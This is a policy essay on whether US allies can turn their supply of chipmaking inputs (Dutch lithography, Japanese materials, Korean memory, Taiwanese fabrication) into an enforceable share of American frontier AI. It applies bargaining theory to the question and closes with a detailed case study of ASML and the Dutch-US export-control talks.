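# What allies supply to American frontier AI, and whether it can buy them an enforceable share

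## What an American AI effort needs from its allies

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the effort to build them. In late 2026 most of that effort goes on inside a few American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of these companies openly aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. They train and run their models on very large numbers of specialised processors. American firms design most of those processors, but making one takes lithography machines from the Netherlands, a factory in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and materials from Japan. Britain and Canada have supplied many of the researchers. (Taiwan counts as an ally throughout, although the United States has no defence treaty with it.)

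These countries already get paid for what they supply. It is much less clear whether they can also use that supply to get a lasting claim on the models, the profits or the decisions, and the answer probably differs by input.

No joint project to build AGI currently exists, either among the allies or between them and Washington. "The American effort" therefore means private US companies that work under US law and buy what they need on the market. An ally can sign contracts with these companies, but the US government can override those contracts. A state-led project remains possible, and an ally would then negotiate with a government that can sign treaties.

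### One processor, from design to data centre

The United States largely covers the first step in making an AI processor, which is designing it. Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia or AMD, both American, work on a leading chip for a year or longer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the staff of such firms in the tens of thousands. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* explains that the engineers validate the design with electronic design automation software and can license reusable blocks of circuitry. Synopsys and Cadence, the two leading makers of the software, are also American, but some of the blocks come from Arm, a firm in Cambridge, England, that the Japanese group SoftBank controls.

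The factory, or fab, then needs wafers to print on. A wafer is a disc of extremely pure silicon, typically 300 millimetres across. Its makers grow the silicon in a furnace, slice it, polish it until it is very smooth, and clean it, because a defect can spoil a chip. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, lead the wafer market. Other Japanese companies, such as JSR and TOK, make photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that goes on the wafer before printing. The United States has some producers of these materials, but the industry relies on Japan.

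The mining stage of the supply chain lies outside the allied countries. China has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers receive originates there, as Ruberry reported in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (2026). China, in turn, depends on US allies for purified silicon. It is the largest source of the raw material, but Germany and South Korea purify about 69 percent of the silicon it uses, according to Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*.

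Lithography machines print by projecting a pattern of light onto the photoresist, layer after layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of EUV machines, according to the London institute Chatham House. Between printing steps, other machines lay down thin films, etch them away and look for flaws. The United States is strong in these machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, though Tokyo Electron of Japan is a major rival.

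The most important fabs belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, describes TSMC as the maker of almost all AI chips. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so a little of this manufacturing takes place in the United States, though under Taiwanese ownership.

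The fab produces a logic die, the part that calculates. On its own, the die would be idle much of the time because data would reach it too slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes a smaller amount. Joining the die and memory into one unit is a separate step called advanced packaging. TSMC does much of it, and the Taiwanese firm ASE does some. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, supplies an insulating film for the base on which the parts sit.

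The foreign suppliers of the hardest parts seem to collect a fairly small portion of what American companies spend on AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that the four chip designers it follows spent roughly $53 billion in 2025 on producing their chips, including logic, packaging, memory and smaller parts. That excludes the rest of the data centre: network switches, ordinary processors to direct the work, storage, cooling, power equipment, the building and the land. American companies lead in much of that surrounding equipment, and they do most of the spending. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the largest US technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion. The two sums cover different years and different sets of firms, so the wide gap between them supports only a rough conclusion, not an exact share.

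Electricity is mostly a domestic matter for the United States, and a growing problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list grid capacity and permitting among the constraints that make the American lead fragile. This is why there is interest in Canada and the Nordic countries, which can offer power and sites.

Finally, an American AI effort needs researchers to design and train frontier models. These researchers come from all over the world, and the United States educates many of them. But universities in Toronto and Montreal trained several of the people who made modern AI work, and DeepMind, one of Google's main AI laboratories, began as a London start-up.

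### Who controls a position in the chain

The Dutch supplier of lithography machines is ASML, a company with shareholders, not the Dutch government. The government can refuse ASML an export licence, but it does not own the machines or set their price.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements in 14 layers. For each country, they list what its companies supply separately from what happens on its territory. The two lists can differ a great deal. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four activities, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link proves government control. American companies' chip tools may also be made abroad. Applied Materials and KLA both manufacture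 in Singapore, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift*.

This matters for bargaining because a government can only offer or withhold what it knows it has and has some legal means to direct. When Liu and Turobov compared the map with 117 policy documents, about a third of all references were to four elements, including public subsidy and data governance, while a third of the 137 elements were never mentioned. A finance ministry that thinks of AI as models and money may well overlook an input such as packaging film.

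### Dependence in both directions

Although the parts come from abroad, most of the finished computing power ends up in America. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, as of 27 October 2026, that 72 percent of AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising. 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026. Epoch can track the chips through customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan.

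The allies hold a small share of frontier computing capacity. In early 2026, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's research note, put the European Union's share at less than 5 percent and the combined share of all countries outside the United States, China and the EU at about 5 percent. Germany, Japan and France used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, but they play marginal roles in AI clusters, according to Epoch AI's May 2025 count.

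Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of that capacity is outside the United States. An ally that hosts an American data centre has the building and the jobs, but an American company owns the chips.

The United States cannot build frontier AI without its allies, and the allies have almost no alternative to American frontier AI except Chinese models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes this mutual dependence. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography, optics, measuring equipment, wafers and memory, and they depend on American processors, models and cloud services. For example, Japan's Noetra project, an attempt to build Japanese models for robots and industry, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Those processors very likely contain Japanese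 materials, but the United States could still restrict the processors' sale to Japan.

If allied supply stopped, the Americans would keep every chip they had, and their existing models would run as before. They would lose the growth in computing capacity that a company needs to train a much larger model next year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of the capacity in place at any date is less than a year old (1 − 1/3.3 ≈ 0.7). An ally that lost access to American models or cloud services would feel it the same day. This difference in timing seems to favour Washington in a short quarrel, and the allies in a long one if the missing part is slow to replace.

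### How American law follows foreign goods

The United States can also restrict goods that never touch American soil. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls apply to an item made abroad if it meets two conditions. Its maker must have produced it directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology, and its destination or user must be one the rule covers. *Part 734* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations at the Commerce Department, as it stood in April 2026, also covers foreign products that contain American parts. For most destinations, the controls apply once controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of the product's value. For certain chipmaking machines bound for China, there is no minimum, and a single chip inside the machine can be enough if the factory that made the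 chip used the specified American technology. Since nearly every modern chip factory does, very few advanced machines fall outside the rule on technical grounds.

The zero threshold has exceptions. For one class of chipmaking equipment, it lapses if the exporting country has put the machine on an export control list. In effect, an ally can keep that equipment outside American law by adopting its own control. Even when the regulations do apply, the exporter doesn't always need a licence.

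The rule lets Washington restrict a Dutch or Japanese company's sales outside America, but not force the company to sell to Americans. Liu cites its use to cut China off from chip design software. The same logic applies to machines, so an ally that threatened to sell its best equipment to Chinese customers instead would usually need an American licence to do so.

### Chokepoints, purchases and enforceable shares

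A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that has few suppliers, is slow to replace and is hard to design around. All three conditions are necessary, so a chemical with a single maker is not a chokepoint if a rival could match it within months. A part that takes years to make is not one either if engineers can redesign the product to work without it.

Holding a chokepoint does not determine what the holder gets for it. In a purchase, the supplier gets money or a one-off favour and keeps no claim on what the buyer builds. An enforceable share is a lasting claim on the access, returns or decisions of the American effort that Washington cannot withdraw without serious harm to itself.

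Suppose an allied government allows its leading toolmaker to sell forty machines to American chip factories for $10 billion, and Washington adds a tariff cut as thanks. Three years later, the United States reserves the best AI models for American users. The allied government still has the tax revenue from the sale, and perhaps the tariff cut, but it has no remedy because the factories own the machines and are already running them.

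The second government sells the same forty machines at the same price, but its contract stops deliveries, spare parts and visits by the maker's engineers thirty days after its hospitals, companies and agencies lose access to the models. Washington can still cut off access, though it would then have to keep forty delicate machines running without the people who know how to repair them. The clause's value depends on facts outside the contract, such as how many spare parts the Americans have stored and how they could retaliate.

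When Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, the owners took the money and Britain kept no claim on the laboratory's later work. Chatham House now considers the failure to keep DeepMind in British hands a major strategic loss. It advises countries with a specialised strength to trade that strength for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power, in formal agreements with the leading AI companies.

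That would be better than cash alone, but its value depends heavily on who gives the guarantee. A company cannot promise what its government may forbid, and in June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to temporarily suspend two of its models. Brookings warns middle powers against using their supply positions to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The warning is reasonable about tone but harder to follow in substance. A share is enforceable only if Washington would face some consequence for cancelling it, and any clause that imposes a consequence is a form of pressure, even if politely worded.

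## When a needed input becomes bargaining power

A promise from Washington is safer if the ally supplies something the United States would badly miss. Economists have studied this kind of dependence since at least 1945, when Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. His best-known case was Nazi Germany, which bought a large share of the exports of several small countries in south-eastern Europe. Those countries made up only a small part of German trade, so losing that trade would have hurt them far more than it would have hurt Germany. *Beyond asymmetry*, which Hirschman wrote later, describes the book as a study of such lopsided relations and how governments could manipulate them.

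America's allies look weak by Hirschman's measure, since a given amount of trade is a bigger part of a smaller economy. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at a country's position in a network instead of its total trade. Payments, data and parts tend to pass through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can collect information from the traffic. It can also cut a target off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting such a position to gain a bargaining advantage over others in the network. In principle, then, a country as small as the Netherlands could have some bargaining power over the United States.

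In practice the United States has many hubs and an ally has one or two. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant country's power to its ability to combine threats. A foreign company that refuses one American demand can lose access to dollars, chips and software at once. In their model only a dominant country can coordinate threats like this, so the model is a better guide to the pressure an ally would face than to the pressure it could apply.

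### Five questions for each input

Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, sets three conditions that a middle power must meet before a chokepoint gives it real influence. The leading power must be unable to replace the input easily, must lose more than the middle power if supply stops, and must be unable to break the middle power's resistance by escalating. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, drew these conditions from interviews with former officials about the US–Dutch talks on export controls. They lead to three of the following questions:

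1. How long is the replacement time?
2. Who loses more if supply stops?
3. Can the government direct the firm or people concerned?
4. Can the country withstand counter-leverage, meaning the harm the United States could do to it in return?
5. Is the input a continuing flow, or a stock that keeps working once delivered?

The questions about directing the firm and about whether the input is a flow or a stock are additions to Dylan's conditions. The replacement condition has also changed, from whether the input can be replaced to how long replacing it would take.

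**Replacement time** is how long the buyer would need to restore supply from other sources, counting the stocks it holds. If a substitute takes two years to build and the buyer has eighteen months of parts, it goes short for only six months. According to an essay on interest.co.nz, Hirschman had already noticed this defence as part of what he called the supply effect, in which a country uses trade to build stockpiles and shifts its purchases to reliable partners.

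Market concentration is easier to measure than replacement time, but it can mislead. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier scores 10,000, whether its monopoly would last two years or fifteen. Ten equal suppliers score 1,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and use of frontier models about 1,150. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores nearly 9,800 because one country produces nearly all of it. But gallium is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores, and Akimitsu concludes that the concentration comes from processing capacity, which other countries could build.

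**The losses on each side** can have little to do with the input's price. Akimitsu points out that an expensive chokepoint input adds little to the cost of the final product. The danger to the buyer is losing access to the input. Losing a part that earns its supplier $1 billion a year might delay $50 billion of computing equipment (both figures are invented). But the supplier's country could still suffer more relative to the size of its economy, especially if the United States is its largest customer.

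A delay would hurt Washington more because of its rivalry with China. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that middle powers should make use of America's need for them in that contest. This seems right, but most allies would also be worse off if China won, so a threat that might give China the lead would be hard to believe.

**Directing the firm** takes legal powers that a government may not have. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could make its internet companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. A democracy also has far more power to refuse an export licence for a machine than to stop a researcher from emigrating.

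A foreign government may have more leverage over the firm than its own government does. In the interview *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman 2026), Farrell and Newman recount the history of SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers. SWIFT is formally based in Belgium but kept a copy of its data in Virginia. Before the September 2001 attacks, it resisted American subpoenas with help from the US Treasury, which saw its own job as protecting the financial system. After the attacks, the Treasury supported the subpoenas instead.

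Washington can also choose whom to press. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses ASML as an example. To keep lithography tools out of China, the United States could press the company or the Dutch government. A company deciding whether to give in considers only its own losses, while a government also considers the effect on its other companies. Washington can exploit that difference by dealing with firms one at a time. Pressing the government works better when Washington has leverage over one industry and wants a change in another. If Washington can make an ally's leading firm give in by pressing it separately, the ally doesn't really control the input, whatever its legal powers over licensing.

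**Counter-leverage** can be vertical, meaning harsher measures in the same field, or horizontal, meaning measures in other fields such as finance or defence. Its effect depends on how long the ally can withstand it. If American stocks would last a year and the ally's economy could withstand three months of retaliation, the ally would have to concede nine months before any American factory ran short.

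A supplier's influence after delivery depends on whether the input is a **flow or a stock**. Electricity is close to a pure flow because a data centre needs it every second, while a finished processor is a stock. Most of the important inputs are a mixture of the two. The forty machines in the earlier example, for instance, would keep running after delivery but still need parts and repairs.

A strong answer to one question does not make up for a weak answer to another. A government gains no bargaining power from an irreplaceable input it cannot withhold, and little from a chemical it fully controls but buyers can easily replace.

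### A worked example

In "The Bargaining Problem" (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to calculate how two parties would split the gains from a deal. It starts from each party's outside option, meaning what that party would have if the deal failed. Nash showed that only one rule meets a few plausible requirements, such as wasting none of the available gains and treating identically placed parties alike. Under that rule, the parties choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over their outside options.

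Suppose a deal is worth S in total, and without one the United States gets a and the ally gets b. Under the deal, the ally gets the amount x that maximises (S − x − a)(x − b). If the parties can divide the value like money, each gets its outside option plus half of what is left. The ally therefore gets b + ½(S − a − b), or ½(S − a + b).

The numbers below are invented. They show how the ally's share changes when the United States retaliates, finds a substitute, or does both. Negative numbers are losses.

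| Situation | S | a | b | Ally gets | United States gets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No substitute, no retaliation | 100 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Retaliation only | 100 | 20 | −30 | 25 | 75 |
| Substitute only | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Substitute and retaliation | 100 | 90 | −30 | −10 | 110 |

With a good substitute and no retaliation, the ally gets 10, the same as it would without a deal. In the last row, it gives up 10 to avoid retaliation. This is still rational, because it would lose 30 by refusing.

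The example assumes that retaliation costs the United States nothing, which is a large simplification. Real tariffs and export bans also hurt American companies and consumers. If retaliation costs the ally h and the United States c, the ally's share changes by ½(c − h). In the example h is 40, because b falls from 10 to −30. If carrying out the threat also cost the United States 40, the ally's share would return to 45. The formula also assumes that both sides believe the threat and are equally patient. An ally that is less patient because it faces an election soon may well settle for less.

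An ally can increase its share by making its input harder to replace, which lowers a, or by becoming less dependent on America, which raises b. Lowering a by 10 or raising b by 10 increases the ally's share by 5. Spending on domestic computing capacity can therefore improve an ally's bargaining position even if that capacity is far too small to train a frontier model. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find the same motive in a much fuller model, in which governments that expect pressure want to improve what their firms could get by refusing.

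The paper also finds that power grows disproportionately as a country approaches complete control of an input. Controlling 95 percent of supply gives much more power than controlling 85 percent, because the extra 10 percent left to other producers in the second case would be enough for a medium-sized economy to resist. This should worry an ally with a near-monopoly, since a modest rival could take away much of its bargaining power. But such a rival would help the United States less, because it is a larger buyer. If the American effort uses 70 percent of world output of an input, a rival producing 10 percent of world output could meet only a seventh of the American need.

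### How a good bargain goes bad

Suppose the two sides sign the deal in the first row, and five years later an American factory opens that raises *a* to 90. The United States gets 55 by keeping its promise and 90 by walking away. Unless breaking the promise would reduce that 90 by at least 35, the ally should expect the United States to ask to reopen the terms. A new negotiation would give the ally 10, or −10 if the United States also threatened to retaliate.

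The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company deciding where to invest can choose among countries, so a government eager for a mine offers low taxes and a long concession. The company then spends its money on shafts and railways that it cannot take away. Once the ore has proved good and local staff are learning the business, the government needs the company less. It now sees the original terms as far too generous, and it demands higher taxes or takes over the mine.

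An ally that supplies the American AI effort resembles the mining company because it has the most to offer before it delivers, and delivery reduces the buyer's need. The comparison is imperfect because a mine produces much the same ore for decades, whereas chipmaking changes every few years. A supplier that keeps improving its product can keep its bargaining power by making each substitute out of date soon after it appears, but only for as long as it stays ahead.

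Oliver Williamson, another economist, examined how to make such promises hold in "Credible Commitments" (1983). Courts are often slow or unable to enforce a complicated contract, so companies look for other safeguards. One is for a party to put up a hostage, meaning something it will lose if it breaks its word. When both parties put up hostages, both have something to lose, as when two companies each depend on the other's plant for supplies. The best hostage is precious to the giver but of little use to the holder, who might otherwise be tempted to keep it. Williamson's example is a king who loves two daughters equally and should send the plainer one as a hostage.

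In the worked example, the United States would have to put up a hostage worth at least 35 to itself. American-owned servers on allied soil could serve. Ordinary economic interdependence is already a rough exchange of hostages, but the ally has usually put up more than it holds. A hostage can also lose value, so one that was sufficient at the signing may not be when *a* reaches 90.

Chatham House calls alignment with a superpower a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. It advises allies to adopt safeguards, including written conditions under which either side may suspend an arrangement. Those conditions would at least make a breach easy to recognise, but they would not penalise the side responsible.

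### Whether AI could shorten replacement times

The AI that allies are helping to build may make them easier to replace. Akimitsu mentions in passing that AI is among the technologies that change how easily buyers can find substitutes for the inputs AI depends on. There is little evidence on how far this could go, and it probably depends on what makes an input slow to replace.

A hypothetical input might need six years of research and design, then four years of construction and testing. If AI made the research and design ten times faster, the total would fall from 10 years to 4.6. Even if the research and design were instant, the four years of physical work would remain. An input that is hard to replicate mainly because nobody else knows how to make it is therefore much more exposed to AI than one that requires long construction and trial runs.

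Skilled manual work may stay hard to replace for longer. Dylan reports that engineers must learn from experience how to replace the wiring around a nozzle in an EUV light source, and that nobody can automate this work. AGI in the sense used here covers mental work, so it would not do the manual work itself. But it could watch experts and coach beginners, which might cut apprenticeships from years to months. It could also find a chip design or production method that avoids the difficult input altogether. That would be the worst case for an ally, because even the time needed to build a rival factory would not protect it.

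Washington's bargaining position could improve before any of this happened. If it expected AI to deliver a substitute in three years, it could build up stocks, make temporary concessions and refuse permanent ones. Forethought expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to leave middle powers far behind by default. If that is even roughly right, an ally has more to gain by negotiating before such systems exist than after.

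### The case against using chokepoints

Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, argues that middle powers' most promising path is to find a bottleneck between AI progress and its effects in the world, and to build economic and foreign policy around it. guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, is sympathetic to this kind of plan but doubts that it will work as simply as it sounds. In this view, a chokepoint is like a bee sting, which can be used only once. A supplier that cuts off a major customer loses revenue and the technical feedback that keeps it ahead. The customer then looks for substitutes, as China did after the American chip controls. Future founders may also prefer to set up in a country that won't use their companies as leverage.

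These are serious costs, and they apply to threats as well as to actual cut-offs. Former American officials told Dylan they had similarly feared that heavy use of the foreign direct product rule would lead allies to design out American parts. But the objection is strongest against a government that uses its chokepoint repeatedly and for changing aims. Clayton and colleagues' work on fragmentation partly answers it. In their model, a dominant country can gain by binding itself to limit coercion, because others then have less reason to build alternatives and its power lasts longer.

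An ally could try something similar by promising uninterrupted supply unless the United States broke one specific commitment. American buyers would have less to fear from such a clause than from a government that might make a new demand at any time. This restraint can slow the loss of the ally's bargaining power but cannot prevent it, because buyers might still build a substitute and Washington has other reasons to want one, including the danger of a war over Taiwan.

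guywj also observes that a valuable company can attract pressure instead of providing protection, and that the Netherlands has arguably been pushed around more because it has ASML. This looks like the stronger objection. A government that fails the counter-leverage question may be better off selling its input at a high price than trying to bargain with it.

Another worry is what happens when every country follows the same advice. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, compares the result to the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself alarms others, who respond in kind until all are less safe. Farrell argues that governments count the chokepoints they control and the ones that threaten them, but neglect what will happen when many countries build up this power at once. Clayton and colleagues reach the related result that governments pursuing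 economic security without coordination cut too many links and lose too much of the gain from trade.

In *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, Marks answers sceptics by pointing out that the United States and China both rely on supply chains that neither fully controls. That makes middle-power influence possible, but it does little to answer Farrell, who asks what happens after everyone discovers it. A better reply draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that the security dilemma eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A supply clause that takes effect only after an American breach is visibly defensive, unlike a general power to halt exports for any reason of state.

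Farrell's warning applies especially to a product whose inputs are as divided among suppliers as an AI processor's. Suppose four allies each had an input the United States could not do without, and each bargained as if the other three had already settled. With the numbers in the first row of the table, each would ask for 45, making a combined demand of 180 out of a total of 100. Economists have long known that a chain of monopolies, each adding its own margin, produces less and charges more than a single firm would. Washington would naturally respond to four such demands by replacing whichever supplier it could replace soonest, so the allies would do better to agree on one claim and divide it.

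## Dutch lithography machines

ASML would probably take Washington longer to replace than any other allied supplier. The company, based in Veldhoven in the southern Netherlands, is the only maker of machines that can print the finest layers of an AI processor. The Dutch case is also unusually well documented because The Hague and Washington have argued over ASML's exports for years, but those arguments have all been about sales to China. No Dutch government has tried to withhold machines from the factories that make American chips.

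### How an EUV machine prints a chip

ASML makes two main types of lithography machine. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and can print chips down to what the industry calls the 7-nanometre generation. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which can print much finer patterns. Chipmakers use them for the 5-nanometre generation and all later ones, which include leading AI processors.

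An EUV machine prints one layer of a chip as follows:

1. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, each thinner than a human hair, into a vacuum chamber at a rate of 50,000 a second.
2. A laser hits every droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second heats it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. The tin becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and gives off EUV light.
3. A curved mirror gathers the light and sends it into the rest of the machine. Lenses would not work because glass absorbs EUV light. Air absorbs it too, which is why the whole path is in a vacuum.
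4. The light strikes the mask, a mirror that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip and absorbs the light wherever the pattern is dark.
5. More mirrors shrink the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer, where the photoresist reacts to the light.
6. The wafer moves to its next position for another exposure. Once the pattern covers the whole wafer, other machines wash and etch it.

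Much of the difficulty comes from the mirrors. Even the best reflect only about 70 percent of EUV light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten of them (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). The light source has to be extremely bright to make up for this loss.

### Why rivals have not copied it

ASML owes its monopoly partly to American decisions. In 1996, as Dylan recounts, Congress cut the Energy Department's funding for EUV research. The chipmaker Intel formed a consortium to continue the work. ASML and the German optics company Zeiss started their own consortium in 1998, and the two consortia merged in 1999. Intel supported the merger because it wanted more than one possible supplier. Tensions between the United States and Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, the Japanese lithography companies, while ASML received a licence to use the American research. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American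 lithography company, which also had a licence. That left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

Chipmakers did not use EUV machines in volume until about 2019. Estimates of the research cost run to tens of billions of dollars. ASML had help from its customers and suppliers, and in its early years Dutch subsidies paid for around half of its research budget.

A rival would have to reproduce ASML's suppliers as well as its machine. The light source alone has more than 450,000 components. Only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in California, can build it, using lasers from the German company Trumpf. Only Zeiss makes the mirrors. These companies have spent decades adjusting their products to one another. A newcomer would also need a chipmaker willing to lose production while the newcomer fixed its first machines. The original effort took more than twenty years from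 the first consortium to volume use. A well-funded newcomer would be faster because it would know that the design works, but ten years seems a reasonable guess.

### New machines and the ones already running

TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company planned to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, not counting the newest type, called high-NA, whose wider optics print finer lines. ASML plans 30 percent more capacity for 2027 and is considering another 30 percent for 2028. If output rises in step with capacity, that would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML is also trying to cut the time it needs to build and test a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less.

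Even with that increase, ASML had nearly sold out its 2027 production when it announced the plan, and a new order takes more than a year to arrive, so chipmakers can't easily stockpile the machines. At a little over $200 million each, 65 machines cost about $13 billion. That is 2 percent of the $670 billion that the largest US technology companies were expected to spend in 2026 on computing clusters, which need chips made with these machines.

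The machines already in factories need spare parts, software and repairs. Tin debris dirties the mirror that collects the light, and parts of the droplet generator and laser wear out. ASML posts engineers to its customers' factories to deal with this. No factory has had to run EUV machines for long without these engineers, so it is unclear how long the machines would last. Output would probably start to fall gradually within weeks or months, as technicians used up the spares and then stripped some machines to keep others running. A chipmaker with a year's supply of parts and well-trained staff might hold out much longer.

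For a rough comparison, suppose that chipmakers began 2026 with 300 EUV machines. A one-year halt in deliveries would deprive them of 65 more, or growth of about 22 percent, while a halt in service could disrupt all 300. Service is therefore probably the better basis for a lasting claim, since machines need it for as long as they run.

A Dutch government would have trouble targeting the United States with either kind of halt. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) reports that ASML sells almost entirely to Asia and America, and that its largest customer is TSMC. TSMC makes most American AI chips in Taiwan. To slow American AI, the Dutch would have to cut off a Taiwanese company outside the dispute, which would disrupt production of Apple's phone chips as well as Nvidia's processors.

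Delaying orders would be less drastic. The machines are in such short supply that losing a place in the queue could delay a buyer by many months. But ASML decides the order of the queue, and it has no commercial reason to annoy its best customers.

### The American parts of a Dutch machine

ASML builds EUV machines under a US Department of Energy licence that dates from research in the 1990s. Its subsidiary Cymer develops and builds the light source in San Diego. Another subsidiary, HMI in San Jose, makes electron-beam tools that find defects too small for ordinary inspection. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is the old Silicon Valley Group campus in Wilton, Connecticut. The machines also contain many chips that American companies designed with American software.

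These links give Washington very different amounts of power. The licence may not matter much any more, because patents generally last twenty years from filing and those from the original research should have expired. The San Diego factory matters far more, because ASML could not finish any EUV machines if the US government stopped the factory from exporting light sources.

Halting American light sources would be a poor way to secure supply, though, because TSMC and Intel would lose their machines too. Dylan describes a Dutch halt in EUV deliveries as mutually assured destruction at best, and an American halt in light sources would be much the same. Washington can use the American parts in several ways to stop ASML from selling, but it can't use them to make ASML deliver. In a dispute, the staff in San Diego could presumably keep servicing light sources for American customers, but they couldn't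 replace a damaged Zeiss mirror.

The American content in ASML's machines gives Washington much more power over the company's sales to China, where it only wants to prevent deliveries. The foreign direct product rule lets it do that without closing any factory.

### Possible substitutes

The most commonly raised alternative is nanoimprint lithography, which stamps a pattern into the coating on the wafer. It needs no EUV light or special mirrors. The stamps have such fine details that they wear out too quickly, a problem Canon has not solved despite years of investment. Dylan reports that analysts do not expect nanoimprint to replace EUV soon for the most advanced chips. Two other approaches, drawing the pattern with many electron beams and using materials that arrange themselves into lines, also face serious problems.

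Some American start-ups are working on the light source. xLight, in California, wants to make EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of tin droplets, and in December 2025 the US Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in it. xLight plans to feed this light into ASML's machines, which could make them more productive. The accelerator would replace a part that already comes from San Diego, and the machines would still need their Dutch and German parts.

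Substrate, in San Francisco, is a more direct threat to ASML. It is developing a complete lithography system that uses X-rays, and it raised $100 million in 2025 with the aim of producing chips by 2028. That date looks optimistic, because printing thousands of wafers a week with very few defects is much harder than printing fine lines in a laboratory, and the EUV programme spent most of its time on that step. But even a partial success would matter in a negotiation, because Washington could hold out longer if it expected a substitute.

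Chipmakers can also make advanced chips without EUV by using DUV machines to print a layer in several passes. China's SMIC does this, at a higher cost and with more defects. This method would do little to free the United States from ASML, because ASML also dominates the market for DUV immersion machines, with Nikon as its only competitor.

China has the strongest reason to copy EUV. According to press reports in late 2025, a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target was reportedly 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. A working Chinese machine would make Dutch help in keeping machines from China less valuable to Washington. It would not shorten the time American companies need to replace Dutch machines, because they are very unlikely to buy Chinese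 ones.

### The talks of 2022 to 2024

That help began in 2019. Casteels recounts that the Dutch government withdrew ASML's licence to export its most advanced machines to China after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. Chinese factories could still buy DUV machines.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of eleven types of American chipmaking equipment and urged its allies to do the same. The American toolmaker Lam Research suffered most. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge, presented the controls as a first step and as proof that the United States had "skin in the game". The controls also addressed a longstanding Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories do without EUV. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November that Washington could not simply impose such changes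 on the Netherlands, "because the Americans need us too".

President Biden raised the matter with Rutte in January 2023. Later that month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch to limit exports of DUV immersion machines. In June the Dutch government introduced controls on ASML's three most precise DUV models, which can align each new layer with the one below to within 1.5 nanometres.

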